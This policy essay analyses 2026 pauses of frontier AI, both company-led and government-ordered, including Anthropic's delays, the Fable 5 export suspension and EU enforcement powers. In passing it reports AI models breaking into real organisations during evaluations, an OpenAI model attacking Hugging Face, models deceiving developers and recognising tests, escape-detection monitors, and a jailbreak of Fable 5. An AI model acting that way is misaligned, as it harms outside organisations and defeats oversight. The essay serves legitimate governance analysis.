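OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and replaced it instead of repairing it. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. A replacement solves the problem only if it passes the tests the old model failed. It can also bring new risks, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement.

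OpenAI's decision to shelve 6.1 is probably the best evidence that a company will give up a product for safety reasons without being ordered to. The failures were in alignment, where it is easy to argue that a few more safeguards will be enough, and OpenAI had planned to release the model within weeks. But the company went only about two months without the new model, and customers could still use its predecessor during that time.

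### Anthropic's pauses

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. In August it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) describes a new system that scans a model's actions as it works and blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment before alerting a person. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and said that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

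When an agent acts quickly, it is right to block it first and ask afterwards. OpenAI's September incident shows the danger of having to wait for people, although its automatic stop was also meant to work without them. The halt to evaluations is harder to judge. Badly isolated tests had become a danger to other companies, but they were also a way to detect problems, and while they are stopped, the developer learns less about what its next model can do. OpenAI handled this trade-off sensibly in August by giving priority to safety and alignment work when it moved research to more secure systems.

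The measures Amodei announced on November 30 did not follow a new incident. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him saying that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, with over 100 more to follow, and that the most sensitive models must now run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

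When a company pauses before training, there is no finished model to steal or misuse, and no customers lose a service. But without a detector or trigger, a precaution like this depends entirely on what the company's leaders think at the time. "Satisfied" is also a poor condition for ending the pause. Anthropic could have said which security tests the new clusters must pass, or how much better its alignment results must be, and let someone check in January.

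Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, argues that outsiders can't verify that a delay took place, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. This slightly overstates the problem. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market listing prospectus, filed on October 26, and the commentary itself acknowledges that a false statement there could have legal consequences. The METR staff embedded at Anthropic might also be able to see when training starts. Still, neither the prospectus nor the METR staff is a substitute for an evaluator whose job is to confirm the date and publish it.

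Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of some others. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company will hold the models back until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. An earlier hold lasted longer. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model back from February to June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead.

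The current hold has not stopped Anthropic from selling new models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company continued to update its top models, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9. The updates may well be safe, and the models on hold may be much more capable. But Anthropic decides which releases count as new frontier models, so outsiders can't tell how much the hold covers. A binding pause would need to define how different a model must be to require a new decision.

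### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Security and alignment researchers may use the model during the wait once Anthropic has approved it for internal use. The wait is an experiment, and Amodei describes it as a first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement. He has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

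The direct effect on speed is probably small. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model made their work 10% faster, they would lose about a day and a half of progress over 14 days without it. They would lose a full two weeks only if the new model doubled their speed. The stronger argument for the rule is that it gives people time to study a new model before it influences the design of the next one. For this to work, the rule should also cover checkpoints from before the end of training. Otherwise, the new model could start contributing before the waiting period begins.

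The 14-day wait before a model can work on its successors is the only one of Anthropic's measures with a trigger and an end date set in advance, which makes it easy to apply and, in principle, to audit. But the end date doesn't depend on what researchers discover, so the model can start that work even if they haven't had time to look for problems properly. A better trial would last until a short list of tests was complete, and for at least 14 days.

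Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, and that Amodei does not promise that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the model. Some projects also advance both safety and capabilities. A better method for catching errors in a model's code, for example, makes the model safer and a better programmer. An outside evaluator could review a sample of the jobs from each wait and report how many seemed not to be safety research. Since the rule is an experiment, these reports would also provide the evidence needed to improve it.

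### Responsible Scaling Policy version 3

Anthropic announced most of its 2026 pauses after it dropped its pledge to stop when its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic now commits to delaying a dangerous model only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, and only until it loses that lead or can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on published Risk Reports.

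Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that some safeguards for more advanced models might be beyond any single company. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. The prospect that those rivals would accept similar limits was what had changed. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, but Congress had passed no such law by the time Anthropic gave up its pledge.

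Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, denies that the change contradicts the idea of if-then commitments, which he helped to develop. He says that in his earlier writing he expected these commitments to work by leading to policy, not by making companies pause voluntarily, and that he generally discussed escape clauses. This is a fair defence of his own consistency but a weaker defence of the company. An escape clause is useful to the public only if people know about it when they decide how far to trust the promise. The pledge was also supposed to hold until regulation arrived, and it ended before then.

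The practical case for version 3 is stronger than the historical one. A company that must stop when a test result crosses a threshold has a strong motive to conclude that the result hasn't crossed it, or to move the threshold. Removing the automatic pause weakens that motive and may make the company's risk reports more honest. But it also means the company could honestly report serious danger and take no action. Zvi adds that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's frontier AI law, so the policy describing when it would pause is not the document it submits to the state.

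Critics say developers tend to redefine a trigger once they reach it. Anthropic made its threshold for novel biological weapons harder to reach, and OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the same month that Astra approached the Critical level. Neither change proves bad faith. OpenAI's stated aim was to cover more of the training process, which would strengthen the framework, and thresholds written before the relevant models existed were bound to need some correction. But there is no neutral way to tell whether a developer is correcting a threshold or evading it.

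One response is retroactive if-then commitments. Supporters want developers to act now as if they had agreed several years ago to the conditions people would have written then. Someone in 2020 might well have said that companies should pause if an AI system showed signs of deceiving its developers, and models have since shown such signs in tests. Supporters think development should stop at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and companies have put them in place. They think potential danger is enough to justify a pause, even if people dispute whether a model has strictly met an old condition.

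Imagining what pause conditions people would have written years earlier is a good way to counter gradual habituation. A rule from 2022 that said "stop if an AI system breaks into another company without instructions" would have sounded uncontroversial, and in July 2026 it would have required more than a two-week pause in some kinds of training. But nobody signed these commitments, and anyone who writes one with hindsight can choose a condition that has already been met. Some early conditions would also have been mistaken, since a weak model that lies in an artificial test may not be dangerous. Requiring a pause for every condition that someone might have written would give far too much power to whoever imagines the conditions.

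A narrower version would work better. Whenever a developer changes a threshold, it could test its current models against both the old and new wording and publish both results. If a model crosses only the old threshold, the developer would have to stay paused until an outside reviewer accepted the reason for the change. This would apply to commitments companies actually made and still let them correct mistakes.

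### Pausing while rivals continue

OpenAI also changed its framework in 2025 so that it may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to 80,000 Hours. Since version 3 of Anthropic's policy, both companies have made their caution depend partly on what other developers do. Each may have good reasons for this, but a single reckless developer could release both from their promises.

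A company can give up only a little time. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could pause twice for six weeks before its rivals caught up, if each pause stopped all its progress and the rivals kept going at the same speed. Most real pauses stop only some of a company's progress, so it could perhaps pause for longer. But a problem that needs a year of work would take longer to solve than any lead in the industry would last, and a pause would matter most for problems like that.

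Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors approved of the delay, but they didn't obviously penalize the company for it. Nobody knows how shareholders would react to a six-month delay, or to a pause that let a rival take the company's largest customers.

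The pauses of 2026 show that large developers can stop expensive training runs, restart them in stages and stay in business, contrary to claims that pausing is technically or commercially impossible. They can't show how often companies pause when they should, because the public hears mainly about the times they did. If ten situations called for a pause and a company stopped in five, it could announce those five and not mention the others. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these cases may have been trivial or part of the same incident, but an outsider would need to see the whole list, including the alerts that did not lead to a pause, to know whether the company had stopped often enough.

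## Government testing programmes and first powers to stop a model

Companies decide which of their pauses to announce. A government could test models without relying on those announcements, and could stop a model that its developer wanted to keep selling. By the end of November 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union each had parts of such a system, but most of their programmes provided little beyond detection.

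| Programme | Detector | Trigger | Power to pause | Release condition | Known effect on a release | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Tests, some before release | None published | None | None | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 for 13 days during further tests | The number of tests, but few results |
| June executive order and August framework | Classified hacking tests | A classified threshold for early government access | None | None | None known | The order's text |
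| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | None known | None | None | None known | Who signed |
| UK AISI | Tests, often before release | None | None | None | Developers repaired some safeguards | The results it publishes |
| Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 | Amazon's report, and possibly a government assessment | None | Export licensing | Negotiated during the suspension | The model was offline for 18 days | The order, but little of the evidence |
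| EU AI Act | Documents, expert alerts and official evaluations | A broad legal standard | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Measures or commitments that the Commission accepts | None known | The law and any published decisions |

### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI, which is housed in the standards institute NIST, later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for evaluations before deployment and for other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

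The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This could matter a good deal for tests involving weapons, because government specialists can compare a model's advice with secret information that no company could use in its own tests.

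However, CAISI can't stop a release, and it has not published a result that would oblige a developer to stop one. Its influence depends on developers' willingness to fix what it finds, which they sometimes do. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user.

The public knows about those flaws because OpenAI chose to describe them. The total of 40 evaluations doesn't show how many found a serious problem, or how often the developer then made changes. CAISI could publish both numbers without revealing dangerous details.

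### The June order and the August framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a second route for testing, limited to hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

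The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order sets no length for the time between the two releases. An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. For hacking, 30 days is probably enough, because testers can run a model against simulated networks many times in that time. It would be far too short for a biological limit evaluation in which amateurs spend months in a laboratory, but the order doesn't cover biology.

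The agencies had 60 days to write the benchmark and the framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline and begun discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The framework comes closer to having a trigger than CAISI's agreements do, because officials set the threshold in advance. But a model that crosses it only qualifies for early government review. The developer doesn't have to wait for the results and may release the model even if they are bad.

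Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training models to do well on it, and avoids showing other governments which attacks worry the NSA. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a model has crossed the threshold. The NSA could reduce this problem by naming the models that have crossed it and saying whether each developer waited for the tests to finish.

### A delay at the government's request

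The clearest case of government testing delaying a release came before the framework was ready. On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because officials had asked it to limit the release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, officials also approved each company individually. CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

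OpenAI went along with this reluctantly. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It accepted a limited preview as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

A source told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Legally this may be right, and OpenAI could have refused the government's request, but the request was barely voluntary. OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best model off the market. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, connected that action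 to the June order. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the order.

The 13-day limit gave CAISI time to test, which is useful even if the tests found nothing, but it lacked a standard. OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and officials did not publish what test result would have kept the model in preview or allowed its release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CAISI's findings ended the delay or the two sides reached an agreement.

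### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to press reports. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord mainly concerns one of the four parts, the detector. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own safety policy, which is not the job of any of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators. This check would be useful, but the company would still decide how to respond to a bad audit, and the public would learn of one only if the auditor could publish it. The accord is not known to have changed or delayed a release.

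Incident reporting may become stricter. Trump's new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It isn't clear what law would let the task force punish a company that refused.

### British testing and an American objection

UK AISI also tests models before release at developers' invitation, but it has no power to block them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had received more than a dozen reports from the institute about weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes in response. OpenAI did not say that the reports had delayed a release.

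In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, so the institute's access now depended on American consent as well (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

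A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is a real concern when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, but it would justify a short delay better than an open-ended one. Two government testers are more likely than one to notice a dangerous ability, and UK AISI has more experience than most.

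The administration has since withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph report of October 11 that Reuters relayed. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed it. If the report is right, developers can again give Britain early access without annoying Washington. Even so, voluntary testing is fragile, because a third party's request was enough to take a model away from the testers.

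### How the US government stopped Fable 5

The US government's order to suspend Fable 5 is the closest any government has come to the full detection-and-pause mechanism. Anthropic received the order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

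The order didn't cover Americans, although an American criminal could misuse the model just as easily as a foreign one. A company able to check its users' nationality could therefore have kept selling the model to Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A pause written for safety would have exempted the researchers needed to fix the problem, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a control on foreign employees might shut some of them out.

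#### The evidence for the order

The order contained almost no evidence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, Gizmodo reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made the government's case publicly. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

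Anthropic described something much smaller. When it published its statement that evening, the government had given it only verbal evidence. It understood the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It says all eight did, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

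Kessler told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether his bureau had done this evaluation, he said such work belonged to CAISI. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original safeguards, which were in place when the government acted, and the improved ones were extraordinarily strong.

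The officials could still have been right to act first. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and someone had already got past its safeguards. They could not have known at once whether the same technique would unlock anything worse. This uncertainty justifies a stop of a few days, long enough to try the technique on other models and look for more dangerous uses. It only weakly justifies 18 days, unless the government had evidence that it hasn't disclosed. Unnamed sources have suggested a fear that a China-linked group would use the technique to reach Mythos, but The Next Web, in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, treats this as unconfirmed.

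#### A possible trigger

Anthropic responded with a proposal that might supply the missing trigger. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The draft would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
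- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first question, since weaker models could do the same things. A technique that worked at the first attempt, opened up many kinds of attack and was already circulating online would score high on every question. Under a rule requiring a pause only for high scores, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online.

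The draft scale has two gaps if governments want to use it to decide when to suspend a model. Anthropic says it would start work on countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it doesn't propose a score at which officials should suspend a model. And the companies that would face suspension are writing the scale. CAISI could fix both problems by adopting its own version of the scale, scoring new jailbreaks itself and publishing the score that would lead to a suspension.

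#### Whether the government had the authority

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which the export-control bureau privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The bureau doesn't have to consult the public first, and Kessler said it doesn't need other departments to sign off, as they would on an ordinary licence decision. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time anyone had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

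The legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce restricted every foreign national but relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. Commerce also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that using a model over the internet is an export.

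Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, but only if the technology itself is released. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can collect millions of answers and train a copy on them, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the rules.

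Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, such as those containing the information needed to build a cyber weapon. But Lutnick's letter targeted the models as a whole, and a ban on every use is harder to defend than a ban on dangerous answers. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because it saw a gap in the law.

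Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal uncertainty matters for the next case because developers who expect to win in court have less reason to obey Kessler's warning, and a regime that depends on this power could lose it when it was most needed. Export law may be no better at stopping open models, since it exempts software that is already widely available.

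#### What ended the suspension

While the order was in force, Sacks said he hoped that "Anthropic remediates the safety issue, the export control is lifted" and Fable 5 returns to general release (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's new classifier seems to have met this condition for lifting the order, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The final terms were broader. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Most of this concerns future conduct, which no one could have verified on June 30, so the release condition had become partly a settlement between the government and the company.

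Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also does not bind any other developer. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, four weeks after the president had signed an order ruling out mandatory preclearance.

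Outsiders can check the order's wording because Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. But they depend mostly on what Anthropic and a few officials have chosen to say about Amazon's findings and CAISI's conclusions. A short public report from CAISI, with the dangerous details removed, would have let independent experts judge whether the stop was necessary.

### The European Commission's powers

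The European Union has the clearest legal power to take a frontier model off the market. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under its AI Act since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission works through its AI Office, and a case can go through six steps:

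1. A developer tells the Commission about a model within two weeks of learning that it has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations of training compute.
2. The Commission can demand documents and information. A panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert about a risk.
3. If the documents aren't enough, or a systemic risk needs investigating, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
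4. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
5. The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must first see the preliminary findings and have a chance to respond, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

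This procedure has more of the four parts than any American programme. The Commission can learn of a model while it is still in training, and can examine it without the developer's consent. A company facing a restriction would also have a chance to answer the case against it, which Anthropic did not have before it lost Fable 5.

The trigger is weaker. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but the Act doesn't say what test result would count as one. It sets no separate standard for a recall beyond requiring that it be necessary and appropriate. A voluntary code of practice partly fills the gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write down in advance the level of risk they would accept, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Since each developer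 writes its own criteria, these are if-then commitments that a regulator monitors. The Commission could strengthen them by publishing minimum criteria for the most dangerous abilities.

Speed is another weakness. The Act has no equivalent of the 90-minute deadline in June, and a case that goes through information requests, an evaluation and a dialogue could take months. The Commission may skip some of these steps, but a developer would probably challenge a recall based on little evidence.

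Fines may not deter the largest companies either. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would face a maximum of $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. Suppose one model brings in half of that revenue and a quarter of the model's sales are European. The fine would then equal about three months of the model's European sales, so a company that ignored a restriction for longer could earn more than it paid. A large company would probably obey, since refusing would risk further fines and the loss of business customers who don't want to break the law. A small developer with a dangerous model and little European business could have less reason to obey.

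The powers also mostly cover models on the European market. The Commission has little power over a company in California that uses a dangerous model only for its own research. In July, it had similarly little power over the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face.

The Commission is not publicly known to have restricted or recalled a general-purpose model, or fined anyone over one, in the first four months. No evaluation is known to have changed or delayed a release. The Commission may still have used its powers, because it need not announce a request for documents, and a developer might fix a problem quietly during a dialogue. The Commission could settle the question by publishing a yearly count of its requests, evaluations and the changes developers made as a result.

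## The argument for starting with one working mechanism

By December 2026 several governments could test frontier models, but only the European Union had a clear legal power to take one off the market. Supporters of an incremental regime would get all four parts of the mechanism working for one risk, such as models helping people make biological weapons, and then extend it, rather than try to fill every gap at once. Their argument has five premises.

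| Premise | What it mainly rests on | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can design and pass a full regime soon | Evidence about Congress, judgement about design | A shock could change the politics within weeks |
| 2. Lawmakers can design and pass a narrow mechanism soon | Evidence that the parts can work, a guess about one president | He could veto a narrow law too |
| 3. Running it produces knowledge, trained staff and trust | Some evidence for knowledge, little for trust | Governments could learn much of this without pausing anything |
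| 4. These gains make widening more likely than a broad first attempt would | Judgement | A weak first law could use up the demand for a strong one |
| 5. Enough time remains for several steps | An extrapolation from recent trends | AI could advance too far between steps |

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Starting small could still be the best approach available, because the alternatives also depend on uncertain premises.

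### Why a full regime is out of reach for now

A full regime would have to define the products it covers, find everyone who makes them and know which harms to test for. Drug regulators can usually do all three. Carpenter doubts AI regulators could, because many small developers might build models unnoticed and there is no agreed list of measurable harms. He does think outsiders would notice the largest projects from the computing power they buy.

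Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues that the right rules depend on how clearly people can see the danger. In 2023 and 2024 he expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but he didn't know what form the risk would take or how to test for it. A detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks. He says Anthropic has had this problem with its own scaling policy. When a company writes a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little can take up 95% of the effort (an illustrative figure, not a measurement). Anthropic could rewrite its policy, but a legislature would find it much harder to rewrite a law.

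Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. He would save harsher measures for AI that is more like nuclear material than aeroplanes. He would write rules "for the dangers that are emerging today" while preparing to respond faster to new ones.

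The political half of the premise is easier to check. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by November, partly because Republicans followed President Trump in resisting regulation. Democrats take over both chambers in January. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts their numbers at 56 of 100 senators and at least 250 of 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, in which opponents block a bill by refusing to end debate. If every Democratic senator supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach 60.

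Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Trump stays in office until January 2029. The day after the election, he said he would probably get along with the Democrats, but added, "I have the power of the veto" (Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*).

Voters are less divided than their representatives. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. But people who favour safety rules in general may disagree about a particular law. Wiblin also ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that drove the vote, which is why few Republicans have yet had to fear losing a seat over it.

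All this is good evidence about the present Congress and the next one, as long as nothing shocking happens. Wiblin thinks there might be an incident at least as alarming as the Hugging Face breach, perhaps one that cuts off services ordinary people use, and that it could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act. Those multiples are guesses, but governments do sometimes respond to a disaster by passing laws they had rejected for years. A full regime could then become possible within weeks, but it would also be most likely to be badly written then. Wiblin expects that legislators who know little about AI would join the debate and that some would simply want to punish the companies. So people who think a full regime is impossible today still have a good reason to draft one.

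### What could survive a veto

Limiting a law to fewer risks may win over some senators, but it won't necessarily make a veto less likely. Trump objects to binding rules on AI companies, and a law that let officials stop only models that help with biological weapons would still bind those companies.

Wiblin suggests several ways Congress could act without the president's support. It could pass measures with enough support in both parties to override a veto, some of which might get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. It could add AI provisions, including proper funding for CAISI, to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could hold up nominees for jobs that matter to AI. Committees could also hold hearings, which don't need the president's signature, and question company staff under oath about which models they are training and whether they have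 left embarrassing safety tests unpublished.

Most of these measures would improve detection without giving anyone the power to pause, but one popular idea comes close to providing both. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may be stealing model weights from American companies, and that Congress could make the companies fix this before they train more powerful models. Government hackers could act as the detector by trying to steal a model's weights. If they succeeded, the company would have to stop training anything more capable until a second team had tried and failed. This rule wouldn't make the models safer, but it would give officials practice at stopping and restarting training. Politicians who care mainly about competition with China could vote for it.

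Trump might also sign a modest law. His administration forced Fable 5 offline in June, so it is willing to stop a model in some cases, and Amodei described the June executive order as a small step towards a greater role for government. Landers (2026) reports in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* that after the election Trump promised both to use his veto and to work with Democrats. If he vetoes every binding rule, Wiblin wants California to act as a stopgap. A state law could cover the many frontier developers based there, but a later federal law might override it.

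The design case for this premise is stronger than the political case. Each part of the mechanism has worked at least once, though the parts have rarely worked together. Whether Congress can enact a narrow version before 2029 depends heavily on one man's decisions, and his record gives reasons to expect either outcome.

### Models or companies

Some critics think a mechanism aimed at dangerous models has the wrong target. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should mainly regulate large developers. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which did better on hard problems because it spent longer reasoning before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at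 programming and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

Training compute is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate training data with another model, and whether to count the repeated part of a run twice if it fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. A model that keeps learning after release might never finish training. Legislators could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would try to stay just below the compute threshold.

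Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimated that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier. The law would cover a company that spends $2 billion a year, even if its most dangerous model were a small one trained on a larger model's answers, but not a start-up that spends $50 million turning someone else's published weights into a hacking tool.

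This is a convincing argument about whom a law should cover, and a narrow mechanism can adopt it. A law could require testing at the largest developers because of their spending, and let officials add a smaller company if they had evidence that its model was dangerous. The objection is weaker when it comes to what a pause should stop. A pause order has to specify whether it covers one model, a type of training or everything a company is doing. If the problem is one model's knowledge of pathogens, stopping that model is enough. OpenAI's September pause covered reinforcement learning on all its frontier models because the problem was in the company's defences, which every model relied on.

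Ball and Ramakrishnan's second doubt is about triggers based on dangerous abilities or behaviour. In July 2025, they thought people disagreed too much about which abilities and behaviours were dangerous and how to measure them, and that an early law should mainly help the government find out. People now agree enough about hacking that a law could refer to a result on UK AISI's simulated networks. The doubt still applies to deception, because models increasingly recognise the tests. A first mechanism that covered hacking or biological weapons would avoid most of this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't rule out such rules, since they want model-based regulation "deemphasized" rather than abandoned.

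### What running a mechanism teaches

The companies' own pauses provide the best evidence that practice helps. OpenAI took days to notice a breach in July and minutes to notice one in September. The September incident also exposed a fault in an automatic stop, which probably would not have been found without a real attempt to stop a run.

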